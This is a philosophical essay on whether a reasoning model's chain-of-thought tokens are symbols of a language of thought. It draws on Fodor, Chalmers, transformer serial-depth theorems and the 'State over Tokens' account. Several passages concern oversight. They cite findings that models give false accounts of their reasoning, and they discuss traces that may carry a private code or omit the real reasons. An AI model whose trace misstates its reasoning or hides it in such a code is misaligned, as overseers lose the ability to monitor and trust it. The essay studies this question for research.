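# Reasoning Tokens as Vehicles of a Language of Thought

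## What a language of thought requires, and how a reasoning model produces text

The language of thought hypothesis, a theory in philosophy and cognitive science, holds that thinking is the processing of mental symbols. These symbols have meanings and combine much as words combine into sentences, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Philosophers call this system of symbols Mentalese. A reasoning model is a large language model that generates ordinary-looking language, often at length, before it gives its answer. The question is whether the model's thinking, if it does any, takes place in those words, as a person's thinking would take place in Mentalese.

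Suppose someone gives a reasoning model two clues and asks whether Ann is taller than Cy. Before it answers, the model generates: "Ann is taller than Bo. Bo is taller than Cy. So Ann is taller than Cy." This text has words, grammar and a valid argument, but those don't show that the model thinks in a language. A page of a logic textbook has them too, and nobody supposes that the page thinks. Whether the model thinks in a language depends on what the words do inside it.

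### Vehicle, content and belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the hypothesis its first systematic treatment around 1323. It was later neglected for some four centuries, until Jerry Fodor revived it in a 1975 book. Fodor argued that the best psychology of the day already relied on computations over inner symbols. He held that nobody could learn a first spoken language without already having a mental one, so he did not think the symbols were English.

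Every symbol has a vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries a meaning, and a content, the meaning it carries. Ink on paper and brain states can both be vehicles. The language of thought hypothesis is a claim about vehicles. The same content can have different vehicles, as when "Ann is taller than Bo" is written in ink or sent in Morse code. A vehicle also need not have parts that match the parts of its content. The thought that Ann is taller than Bo is complex, because it concerns two people and a relation between them, but an engineer could wire up a single lamp that lights exactly when Ann is taller than Bo. The lamp would carry the whole content, though no part of it would stand for Ann. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, make the same point about minds: the complexity of a thought's content does not show that the mental representation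 of it has parts.

Philosophers disagree about why a vehicle carries one content rather than another, but Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find that theories have converged on two conditions. The vehicle must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the vehicle would alter behaviour in a way that makes sense given the content. These conditions alone do not explain how a state can misrepresent. If flies usually trigger some state in a frog's brain and bees occasionally do, a bare causal theory implies that the state means "fly or bee" and that the frog never makes a mistake. The usual solution is to say that a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and that a history of selection determines this function. That history is evolution for the frog and training for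 a neural network.

On Fodor's account, to believe something is to stand in the right relation to an inner vehicle with that content, a view known as representationalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states this as a schema: a subject S believes that p if and only if there is a mental representation P such that S bears the belief relation to P, and P means that p. Someone who believes that Ann is taller than Cy and someone who merely hopes so have the same mental sentence but differ in their relation to it. Most defenders of the schema explain each relation as a functional role, meaning what the sentence does in reasoning and action, and use "belief box" as shorthand for the role of belief.

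One obvious difficulty for the schema is that most people believe, in some sense, that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but hardly any of them have ever had a mental sentence to that effect. Fodor therefore restricts the theory to beliefs that do causal work in an actual episode of thinking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed the objection further with an example from chess. A programmer had said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no part of the program contained any such statement. Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a system handles from the rules by which it handles them. The rules may be implicit in how the system works.

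The reply matters for the Ann trace (a trace is the whole sequence of tokens that a model generates for one problem before its answer). The conclusion there depends on the general principle that if one thing is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. The trace does not contain that principle, but representationalism requires explicit sentences only for the premises and the conclusion that the thinking passes through. So the absence of such a principle is no evidence that a trace is not thought, though the absence of a premise that the answer depended on would be.

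### Structure, and processes that respect it

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a theory of mind classical if it makes two claims. The first is that mental representations have combinatorial structure. Some are atomic, and others consist of parts whose contents and arrangement determine the content of the whole. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure. Their standard example is an operation that takes any representation of the form "P and Q" and yields P, whatever P and Q mean and however long they are.

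Both claims depend on the notion of a constituent, which is narrower than the notion of a part. The constituents of "Ann is taller than Bo" include "Ann", "Bo", "taller than Bo" and the sentence itself. "Ann is" is not a constituent, even though the two words are adjacent, because the sentence's meaning is not built from it. The sentence also has two roles, the taller person and the shorter person. Bo fills the shorter role in the trace's first sentence and the taller role in the next.

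A process that respects this structure would take any two sentences of the form "a is taller than b" and "b is taller than c" and produce "a is taller than c". It would have to recognise the same b in both sentences, although b comes second in one and first in the other, and then drop it. It would work whether a, b and c were strangers or buildings. This inference is not quite as formal as the step from "P and Q" to P, because the conclusion no longer follows if "is a friend of" replaces "is taller than". The process must therefore also respond to the particular relation, using either an additional premise or a rule for that relation alone.

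Fodor and Pylyshyn mean all this literally. They compare two toy machines that both get from "A and B" to "A". One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The other is a network of labelled nodes in which activity at the node labelled "A and B" causes activity at the node labelled "A". On the tape, the symbol for A is a physical part of the symbol for "A and B". In the network, only the labels have this structure, and they are part of the diagram, not the machine. Changing the symbols on the tape therefore changes what the first machine does, but relabelling the nodes has no effect on how the network runs.

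That contrast also applies to reasoning tokens. The English words in a trace might be like the marks on the tape, or like the labels, which help a reader but play no part in the mechanism. The toy machines leave out a third possibility, that the mechanism depends on the tokens but not on what they mean in English.

One argument that minds have such structure starts from productivity. A person with a finite stock of concepts can, in principle, think indefinitely many thoughts, such as that Ann is taller than Bo, that she is taller than Bo's sister, that she is taller than Bo's sister's teacher, and so on. A finite brain cannot store a separate vehicle for each thought, but it can build them from parts. Critics answer that nobody ever thinks more than a finite number of thoughts, so the unlimited capacity is the theorist's idealisation and may not need explaining.

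Systematicity is a better premise because it involves no infinity. Anyone who can think that Ann is taller than Bo can also think that Bo is taller than Ann. If every thought had a partless vehicle of its own, like the lamp, there would be no reason to expect this. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare that case to a traveller with a phrase book, who can memorise one sentence without becoming able to say the next. But if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different roles, anyone who can have one can have the other. Likewise, anyone who can draw the conclusion about Ann, Bo and Cy can draw it about any other three people, because a single operation covers all the cases.

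These arguments were aimed at connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, from which today's language models descend. Fodor and Pylyshyn could grant that some networks are systematic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument, one can build a network that represents both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, but one can just as well build a network that represents only one of them. The bare idea of a network therefore doesn't explain why the minds we know are all systematic. They also thought that a network with the required structure would only be implementing a classical system. Philosophers have disputed nearly every step of this. Some doubt that human thought is as systematic as the argument assumes. Others, including Chalmers in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, deny that structured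 representation in a network has to implement a classical system.

The systematicity argument is easy to misapply to written text. *Explainability Through Systematicity*, a paper on AI and explanation, distinguishes the systematicity of thinking, a pattern in what a thinker is able to think, from the systematicity of what is thought, a structure in the contents. A trace in English has structure because English does. For example, if "Ann is taller than Bo" is a sentence, so is "Bo is taller than Ann". This structure bears on the language of thought only if the model's own abilities are related in the same way, and are so related because its vehicles share parts.

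### Six marks of a language-like format

A language of thought requires more than structured representations, since maps and pictures have structure too. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022), which surveys the evidence from perception, infant and animal reasoning, and adult intuition, therefore lists six further properties that make a format more language-like. The Ann trace illustrates most of them.

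- Discrete constituents: separate parts stand for separate things and features. One can delete "taller" from the sentence and leave "Ann" untouched. In a drawing of Ann standing next to Bo, no separate part means "taller than"; the relation lies in the drawn figures themselves.
- Role-filler independence: a symbol stays the same symbol whichever role it fills. "Bo" is the same name as the shorter person in one sentence and as the taller person in the next.
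- Predicate-argument structure: the format applies a predicate to one or more arguments and so yields something true or false. "Taller than" applies to Ann and Bo. The structure has to be in the vehicle itself, a condition the lamp fails.
- Logical operators: the format has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". The Ann trace has none of these, since "so" only announces a conclusion, but "Ann is not taller than Bo" would supply one.
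- Inferential promiscuity: the representations are available for inference, automatically and without the help of natural language.
- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for a category without its details. "Taller" gives no heights.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the marks as partly independent scales on which a format can be more or less language-like, rather than as necessary conditions. They also make the empirical claim that a system with some of the marks is likelier to have the others. The psychologist Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that the predictions about discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators fit human cognition poorly. If Lupyan is right, falling short on those three marks might not make a model less like human thinkers.

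The list is too easy for reasoning tokens to satisfy in one respect and too hard in another. English sentences have nearly all the marks because they are English, and even a parrot's sentences have them, so the marks are evidence about a model only when they hold of the items its processing operates on. The requirement of inferential promiscuity is too hard, at least as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues word it. They require inference that runs independently of natural language because they are looking for a mental code in infants, animals and automatic cognition, where a spoken language could not explain the inference. No trace in English could meet that requirement. I think it is reasonable to keep the demand that the sentences be generally available for inference but drop the exclusion of natural language, which would rule out English traces by definition.

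### From prompt to trace, one token at a time

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units connected by numerical weights that are adjusted during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (Philosophers use "token" for a single occurrence of a repeatable symbol, but here it has its machine-learning sense.) "Ann is taller than Bo." might become six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. A rarer name could be split into several pieces that mean nothing alone, so tokens need not match constituents.

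To produce one token, the model runs once through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. Each token in the input first becomes a vector, a list of numbers. At every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from the others, so that the vector at the second "Bo" can reflect earlier information about Bo. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "So Ann is taller than", a competent model gives most of the probability to "Cy". The program samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

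*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) defines chain-of-thought reasoning as this loop. Each token u_t is drawn from p(· | P, u_<t), where P is the prompt and u_<t is the sequence of tokens generated so far. The definition doesn't require the output to be meaningful or valid, so nonsense produced by the loop would also count as reasoning.

The vectors complicate the comparison with Fodor's tape. Chalmers distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. On the representational version, thought involves representations with sentence-like structure. On Fodor's computational version, the symbols that make up those representations are also the basic units of computation. A language model can represent a sentence as a sequence of vectors, one per word. The vectors are discrete constituents, but the model does arithmetic on the individual numbers inside them, most of which have no clear meaning on their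 own. So a model could satisfy the representational version and fail the computational one. Chalmers accepts the representational version for humans and rejects the computational one.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that only the tokens carry over from one forward pass to the next. They write the loop as S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), where the model M takes the sequence S_k and produces one token, which the program adds to the end. In practice, software also keeps a cache of activations from earlier positions so that the model does not have to compute them again. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute exactly from the tokens.

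This is correct about information, but although the tokens determine the activations, they do not state everything the activations encode. Later passes read the cached activations, which earlier passes computed. When the model reaches the full stop after "Bo is taller than Cy", its activations may already encode that Ann is taller than Cy, and the pass that generates "So" can use that result before any token states it.

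The loop also explains why the trace is useful. The number of layers is fixed, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. A model that writes an intermediate result into the text can start the next pass from that result. Millière and Buckner cite theoretical work showing that this lets models solve inherently serial problems that no single pass could solve. Comparing the heights of three people probably poses no such problem for a current model, but a shuffled list of several hundred comparisons might.

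### What training rewards

The model learns English in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people who use phrases like "taller than" with their ordinary meanings. Further training turns it into an assistant, and reasoning models then undergo reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of this last stage, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable.

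Under this scheme no one grades the trace. If one attempt contains the three sentences about Ann, Bo and Cy, another contains "Bo is taller than Ann", and both end in the right answer, they earn the same reward. The reward still shapes the trace indirectly. Over many problems, correct intermediate results should lead to correct answers more often than false ones do, so traces with correct results should become more common. Sentences that contribute nothing but happen to accompany correct answers also become more likely. Levy and colleagues conclude that methods that optimise only the answer put no specific constraint on reasoning tokens, as long as the tokens serve that answer.

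The tokens therefore have two selection histories, one that favoured human usage and one that favoured whatever raised the score. Anyone who ties content to function has to say which history determines what "Bo" stands for in a trace. The choice matters only where the two histories favour different uses of the word, and in those cases there is less reason to read it as it is used in English.

### Five tests for a vehicle of thought

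We can derive five tests from the language of thought theory combined with how a reasoning model produces text. The tests apply to the tokens as the model processes them. Levy and colleagues distinguish these tokens from the "reasoning text", which is the same string as an English speaker reads it.

1. Content: the token must mean something for the system, and not only for its readers. By the two conditions above, "Bo" must carry information about Bo, and the model must use it as information about Bo. There must also be a difference between using it correctly and using it wrongly.

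2. Structure: the string must consist of reusable parts that make the same contribution wherever they occur. English grammar guarantees this for a reader. For the model it is an empirical matter whether the "Bo" that ends one sentence and the "Bo" that begins the next count as one symbol.

3. Processing: what the model does with the string must depend on how its parts fit together. If an experimenter replaces the three names throughout, the conclusion should change its names and nothing else. If the second sentence becomes "Cy is taller than Bo", the conclusion should no longer appear, since Ann and Cy could then stand in either order. Fodor would ask for more than this, namely that the symbols be the basic units over which the computation runs. The test does not include that demand, because most neural network models, as Chalmers observes, have no symbols of that kind and would fail it from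 the start.

4. Cause: earlier steps must bring about later ones. For Fodor a train of thought is a causal sequence, and a list of true sentences in a sensible order is not yet a train of thought. The model might have reached its answer from the prompt alone, with the trace as an accompaniment. The natural check is an intervention, in which an experimenter changes a token and observes whether the continuation changes to match. Passing this test does not guarantee passing the one on processing, since a later step could depend on the mere presence of an earlier sentence, or on its length, and not on who is taller than whom.

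5. Attitude: the sentence must play the role of a belief, a supposition, a wish or some other attitude. A model can generate "Ann is taller than Bo" as a premise it goes on to rely on, as an assumption it means to refute, or as a quotation from the question, and the tokens are the same each time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to interpret AI systems through attitudes of this kind, and Millière and Buckner describe the proposal as concerned with generalised attitudes, which need not share every feature of human belief and desire. A model could therefore pass without believing things in quite the way people do. The test applies to whole sentences only, since "Bo" by itself is not something anyone could believe.

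## The view that the written sentences are the symbols of thought

The most direct answer is that a reasoning model thinks in the sentences it generates. "Ann is taller than Bo" would then play the same role in the model's thinking that, on Fodor's account, a sentence of Mentalese plays in a person's. Philosophers defended a similar view about people long before language models existed.

### People who think in English

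Gilbert Harman, in the book *Thought* (1973), held that thinking uses inner sentences, which can belong to the thinker's own language. On this account, someone who learns English comes to use its sentences as inner representations, as well as learning to translate between English and an inner code. The language of thought thus grows to include English. The thinker uses each sentence together with a grammatical analysis of it. "Visiting relatives can be tiresome" corresponds to two thoughts, one about paying visits and one about receiving them, and the analysis determines which one the person is having.

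Peter Carruthers made the narrower claim in *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996) that conscious propositional thinking takes place in imagined sentences of natural language, while unconscious thinking may use another medium. In "The cognitive functions of language" (2002), he gave language a different role, proposing that natural-language sentences are the medium in which the mind combines the results of its many specialised systems, such as those for space, number and other people. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, groups this claim with a similar one by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and contrasts both with the view of Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues that language serves mainly to communicate thoughts and only reflects their sophistication.

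The 2002 thesis is the more useful model for reasoning tokens because it allows a great deal to go on outside language, which defenders of the view that written sentences are the symbols of thought also need. A person who thinks in Mentalese still needs a brain that operates on the Mentalese sentences, and Fodor allows the rules the brain follows to remain implicit. Defenders can likewise treat the tokens as the symbols and the forward pass as the processor that turns one string of symbols into the next. Activations are then part of how the processor works, much as neural firing is for Fodor.

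### The six marks, applied to tokens

Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that the representations in neural networks have no literal parts. A sequence of tokens does have them, since "Ann is taller than Cy" contains "taller" just as the tape of their first toy machine contains its symbols. Two occurrences of the same token are also exactly alike, so recognizing a repeated symbol doesn't require deciding how similar two patterns must be, as it does with neural activity.

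Tokens, then, are better discrete constituents than neurons, but they are not always the right ones. Rare names split into pieces, and even a name that stays whole can have more than one token. Many vocabularies attach the preceding space to a word, so the "Ann" that opens the trace and the "Ann" in "So Ann is taller than Cy" are different entries, and the model has to learn that they name the same person. One can reasonably reply that the symbol is the word and that tokens only spell it, as letters do in a book. But this gives up part of the advantage, since the model must then reassemble the symbols in its activations before it can use them.

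Role-filler independence holds quite literally for the trace. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the vector entering the first layer at position i is x_i = WE(w_i) + PE(i). WE(w_i) depends only on the token and PE(i) only on its position, so "Bo" contributes the same first term wherever it appears. But a token's position does not determine its role. In "Bo is shorter than Ann", Bo comes first and is still the shorter of the two, so the model has to work out who fills which role from the surrounding words.

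The trace plainly has predicate-argument structure as English, but whether a model treats it as structured is harder to say. Millière and Buckner review experiments on small transformers trained on text the researchers controlled. The networks were nearly perfect when a known word appeared in a new place within a familiar construction, which is what swapping Ann for Bo requires. They failed almost completely on constructions nested more deeply than any in training, although later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test material.

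Logical operators give written tokens an advantage over pictures and maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither the negation of a map nor the disjunction of two maps is a map. English has words for both operations, and a model that considers cases and rejects some will use these words in its trace. They count as operators for the model only if they change what it generates afterward.

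The evidence for inferential promiscuity is mixed, even without the clause that excludes natural language. Millière and Buckner cite work which found that language models can form a mechanism for syllogisms that works regardless of subject, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion is false. People make the same kind of mistake. A model can therefore draw inferences from sentences in the trace on many subjects, but the subject can interfere with the inference.

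Abstract content is the easiest of the six marks for tokens to satisfy, and Rothschild's argument below concerns how much that abstraction matters for reasoning. Even if a model's sentences had all six marks, the model might not use those sentences.

### The argument from serial depth

However, there is reason to think that a model must use its tokens on long enough problems, because of the order in which a transformer, the usual type of language model, does its arithmetic. A step here is whatever one layer can do, and steps are sequential when each depends on the result of the one before.

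1. Within a forward pass, each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a model with L layers can carry out at most L sequential steps in one pass.
2. Attention lets a layer read activations at earlier positions, but only those that the layer below produced there. A chain of computation can therefore move to a later position as it climbs, and can never go back down. It crosses at most L layers, however many positions it visits.
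3. For this reason the cached activations add breadth and no depth. Suppose a 60-layer model first works out that Ann is taller than Cy at layer 40, while processing the full stop. The next pass can pick up that result at layer 41 and has 20 layers left in which to use it.
4. Sampling a token opens a way back to the bottom. The token depends on the output of the top layer, and the next pass takes it in at the first layer, so a result that finds its way into the token has all L layers ahead of it again.
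5. T generated tokens thus allow a chain of up to L × T steps. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 60,000 steps instead of 60.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put this on a firmer footing, since "layer" is a loose notion. They break the computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and ask for the longest chain that does not pass through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. On this count a longer input does add some depth, because adding up n numbers two at a time takes about log₂ n rounds. But the effect is small. For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

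depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens in the input. Take 60 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With an input of 1,024 tokens the depth is 60 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 4,500, and with an input 1,024 times as long it is 5,100, an increase of 13 per cent. Generating 1,000 tokens raises the limit about a thousandfold.

The limit on the depth of a single pass has not changed much either. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in openly available models follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, and that no openly available reasoning model exceeds 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. The limit comes from the architecture, and designs that feed vectors back into the network without writing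 tokens would raise it.

L × T is a maximum that the model will normally fall short of, because everything that passes from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next has to fit into one token, and a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits. The argument also doesn't apply to short problems, such as the one about Ann and Cy. But if a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, and the model solves it by carrying them out, some of the intermediate results must have gone through the tokens, so the tokens must pass the test of cause.

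### What generated steps provably add

Theorists have proved theorems that make this picture precise by comparing transformers with standard classes of problems. They hold the number of layers fixed and let the input length n grow. The smallest class, AC⁰, contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ adds majority gates. NC¹ allows the depth to grow as log n but limits gates to two inputs. L contains the problems solvable with very little memory, P those solvable in polynomial time, and P/poly those solvable by circuits of polynomial size.

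Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that t generated tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that T tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Their proof uses one token per gate. The information added at each position encodes the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the model writes the gate's output as the next token, which later passes can fetch. The two papers make different assumptions about the model's numerical precision.

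| Tokens generated | Merrill and Sabharwal: precision grows as log n | Li and colleagues: constant precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | within TC⁰ (earlier work) | within AC⁰ |
| about log n | within L | within AC⁰ |
| about n | at least all regular languages | at least all circuits with about n gates |
| polynomial in n | exactly P | exactly P/poly |

The regular languages in the table are the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. One example is parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A model solves it by writing "odd" or "even" in its trace after each digit, according to the number of 1s so far.

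The row for log n shows that a short trace adds little. Li and colleagues explain that this happens in their case because a sequence of about log n tokens has only polynomially many possible values, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. This would also apply to traces as short as the one about Ann.

Whether these results depend on an unproved assumption varies with the transformer's numerical precision. At constant precision they don't, because AC⁰ circuits provably cannot decide parity, so a long trace gives a transformer an ability it would otherwise lack. Constant precision is also more realistic in one respect, since real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. When precision grows with the input, showing a gain requires a conjecture. In Merrill and Sabharwal's result, a linear number of steps adds power only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Li and colleagues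 need the same assumption to show that such a transformer cannot multiply out a long list of permutations of five objects in one pass, and the weaker assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P/poly to show a gain in general.

In their August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta write that a lower bound on a related kind of shallow circuit would still be a technical breakthrough, because the usual proof methods do not work on it. A proof that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ would make the conditional results unconditional. If the two classes were equal, the gain on the permutation problem would disappear at growing precision, but the gain on parity at constant precision would remain.

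The view also has experimental support. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the permutation problem. Those that had to answer at once got about 20 per cent right, no better than guessing among five options, while those that wrote out the partial products solved the task. A control network was trained to predict the partial products as extra answers but could not read them back. It did worse than the networks that wrote them out, so the benefit came from reusing the written results and not merely from richer training data.

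The depth argument concerns what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. It also doesn't show that the tokens need to be English. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the tokens represent the truth values of gates, and any fixed code for those values would work as well. The argument makes a strong case that tokens are a medium of computation, but a separate argument is needed to show that sentences are the symbols of thought.

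### Why the medium would be English

One such argument, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that a model pretrained to predict human text should use words in roughly the senses people give them, because those senses help predict what people write next. This holds only if later training doesn't push the words too hard toward other ends. They judge that reinforcement learning has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has, but that much more of it could change this. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave such changes out of their measure of depth, so a trace that becomes garbled in the ordinary course of training still counts as rooted in natural language. A low score therefore doesn't show that the sentences mean what they seem to mean.

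Rothschild offers a different reason, that English is good for reasoning. He observes that the AI systems able to draw sensible conclusions across many subjects, such as physical objects, people's motives and numbers, have all had extensive training on language. Systems that play board games or recognise faces without language excel only at narrow tasks. He thinks this is because language leaves out detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video showing the theft takes about 12 million. The video includes the thief's jacket and the colour of the wall, and a system predicting how the scene continues must predict those too. A system that works in sentences chooses among far fewer continuations, and the differences between them tend to matter. Rothschild concludes that natural language makes general inference computationally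 manageable.

This fits written reasoning well. "Ann is taller than Bo" keeps the one fact that the next step needs and drops everything else about Ann. But the evidence concerns what models learn from, and a model that answers without a trace was trained on the same language. It could have learned abstract distinctions from English and then used them in its activations. Rothschild also acknowledges that for a language model, learning the language and absorbing a huge amount of information written in it are the same process, so the success may be due as much to the information as to the format. He presents the claim, made in 2025, as an empirical one that a single counterexample would refute, such as a system without language training that could predict videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes and of people's aims.

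### Sentences that come already interpreted

If the trace is thought in English, it is unusually easy to find out what a model is thinking. Chalmers describes a project of thought logging, which would record all the important propositional attitudes of an AI system as they change. Most methods for doing this involve interpreting the system's activations. Reasoning traces already consist of sentences that express propositions, so they are in a sense "pre-interpreted". Some also state goals or probabilities, so in the best case the trace would itself serve as the log.

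Chalmers doubts that the best case is common, mainly because of concerns about faithfulness. He cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which found that models often give false accounts of why they answered as they did. A defender of written thought can reply that the trace is the thinking itself, not a report on thinking that happens elsewhere. A false sentence can therefore still be part of the thinking, just as a person can reason from a mistaken belief about their own motives. But this answers only half of the objection. If the real reason for the answer appears nowhere in the trace, something outside the trace produced the answer. Fodor's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", implies that such a reason must have a vehicle somewhere, which in this case isn't a written sentence.

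Chalmers also expects traces to be incomplete and to omit important attitudes. This is a problem for the view only where the missing attitude is a premise that the answer depended on, rather than an implicit rule. His remaining worry is about generality. If a system doesn't reason by means of a trace, a trace that someone elicits from it plays no part in its reasoning and need not reflect it. This limits the method more than the view, which is only about models that do reason by means of a trace.

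### Fodor's argument that a learner needs a prior language

Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that no language learned from others could be a thinker's original medium. On his account, learning what a predicate means is learning when it applies, for instance that "x is taller than y" is true if and only if x exceeds y in height. The learner forms this as a hypothesis and checks it against what speakers say. But forming the hypothesis requires some way of representing that one thing exceeds another in height, and the learner cannot use English for this before learning it. So there must be an earlier medium that can express whatever the learner can come to understand. If the learner had acquired that medium in the same way, it would need a predecessor too, so Fodor concluded that it is innate.

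Critics replied that the regress remains, because if understanding English takes another language, understanding Mentalese should take a third. Fodor answered that nobody learns Mentalese, and that the brain is built to use it, much as a computer is built to run its machine code, without consulting a theory of what the code means. Harman's account suggests a more damaging reply to Fodor. If learning English can consist in coming to think in English, the learner need not first state the meaning of each word in some other medium.

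Children's grasp of number also counts against Fodor. Rothschild cites research by Susan Carey and others suggesting that children need a system of counting words before they understand exact numbers above three. If so, learning symbols can give people thoughts they previously had no means of expressing. A follower of Fodor can reply that the means were already there and that counting brought them into use, but this would need its own evidence. Rothschild finds little evidence for one general inner language that comes before speech. He notes that even Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who defend the language of thought, argue for several smaller languages behind different mental operations.

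Rothschild holds that language models are a counterexample to the argument, because they learned to reason in natural language without first having a language of thought. The example is a good one because it undermines the premise about hypotheses. The network never frames a rule during pretraining about when "taller" applies, and before training, when its weights are random, it has no symbol for height with which to frame one. The network's design does limit which functions its weights can express, and therefore what it can learn, but a range of possible settings isn't a set of meaningful symbols, so such a limit is far from an innate Mentalese.

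Fodor's defenders can respond in two ways. They can deny that the network has learned English, rather than just the patterns in English text. Rothschild uses "reasoning" to mean only that a system draws sensible inferences, and explicitly sets aside whether it has the mental states that go with them in people, so his example is a refutation only for those who accept that drawing such inferences is enough. Fodor's defenders can also reply that the example shows only what is possible for some learner. Rothschild says this himself, and adds that children, who hear far fewer words and start with far more built in, may learn quite differently.

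The other response is that the network acquires an inner code, in its activations, while it learns to predict text. A reasoning model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining, so this code would already be in place when the model starts to write long traces. English might then be only the form in which it records the results. If so, Fodor would be wrong that the medium of thought must be innate, but he may still be right that it is not the language the model writes in.

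## The view that the tokens are machine state whose English meaning is incidental

On the account Levy and colleagues call State over Tokens, a reasoning trace is the working memory of a computation, and its English meaning may have little to do with its role in that computation. They also reject the view that the trace is a kind of report, in which the model merely records its results in English.

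### A whiteboard and a ten-second memory

In their main analogy, a person stands in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, and this continues until the solution is on the board. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, but they might do several calculations in their head before adding a word, and much of that work would never appear on the board. They might also use abbreviations or apparent gibberish, as long as they could count on reading it the same way after the next reset. A visitor who read the board as ordinary prose could easily misunderstand it.

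The person corresponds to the model, the interval to a forward pass, and the board to the token sequence. In the recursion described earlier, each new state is the old board plus one word. Levy and colleagues conclude that a state serves the next step and does not report the previous one. A report of a calculation is defective if it omits a step that mattered, whereas a state can omit that step as long as the next step has everything it needs. "So Ann is taller than Cy" is a good state for a model that is about to answer, whether the model compared the heights or guessed.

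### Catalan numbers, plain and shifted

Levy and colleagues illustrate the point with a function much simpler than a language model. The Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The first is C_0 = 1, and each later one depends on all those before it:

C_n = C_0·C_{n−1} + C_1·C_{n−2} + … + C_{n−1}·C_0.

The sixth number is therefore 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Suppose each call to a function computes one number, adds it to a list, and passes the list to the next call. Computing the sixth number this way leaves the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42.

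The final step needed every earlier number on this list, but the list does not explain 42, because it leaves out the products and sums and a reader can only guess the rule. A different rule, which multiplies the previous number by 2(2n − 1)/(n + 1), produces the same list. For example, 14 × 18/6 = 42. Levy and colleagues also imagine a function that computes two numbers per call and writes only the second. Its list would be 1, 5, 42, and it would have to recompute the missing numbers each time. A trace can thus be incomplete and still be just as useful to the process that produced it.

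The other lesson is that the tokens may not mean what they appear to mean in English. Levy and colleagues describe a function whose list reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from every number on the list, applies the rule, and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 once more and answers 42. The function works as well as the original, although every number on its list is wrong if read in the ordinary way. They suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

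On the shifted list, "24" still means something. It carries information about the fifth Catalan number, and the function uses it as 14, so it meets the two conditions for representation set out earlier. An experimenter could show this by changing 24 to 25. Anyone who knew about the shift could predict that the function would then treat 25 as 15, compute 15 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 15 = 44, and write 54.

### A private code and no content at all

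Two theses are easily confused. The private-code thesis is that the tokens have content, but not the content an English reader finds in them. The no-content thesis is that the tokens stand for nothing and help the model in some other way. The shifted list illustrates only the private-code thesis.

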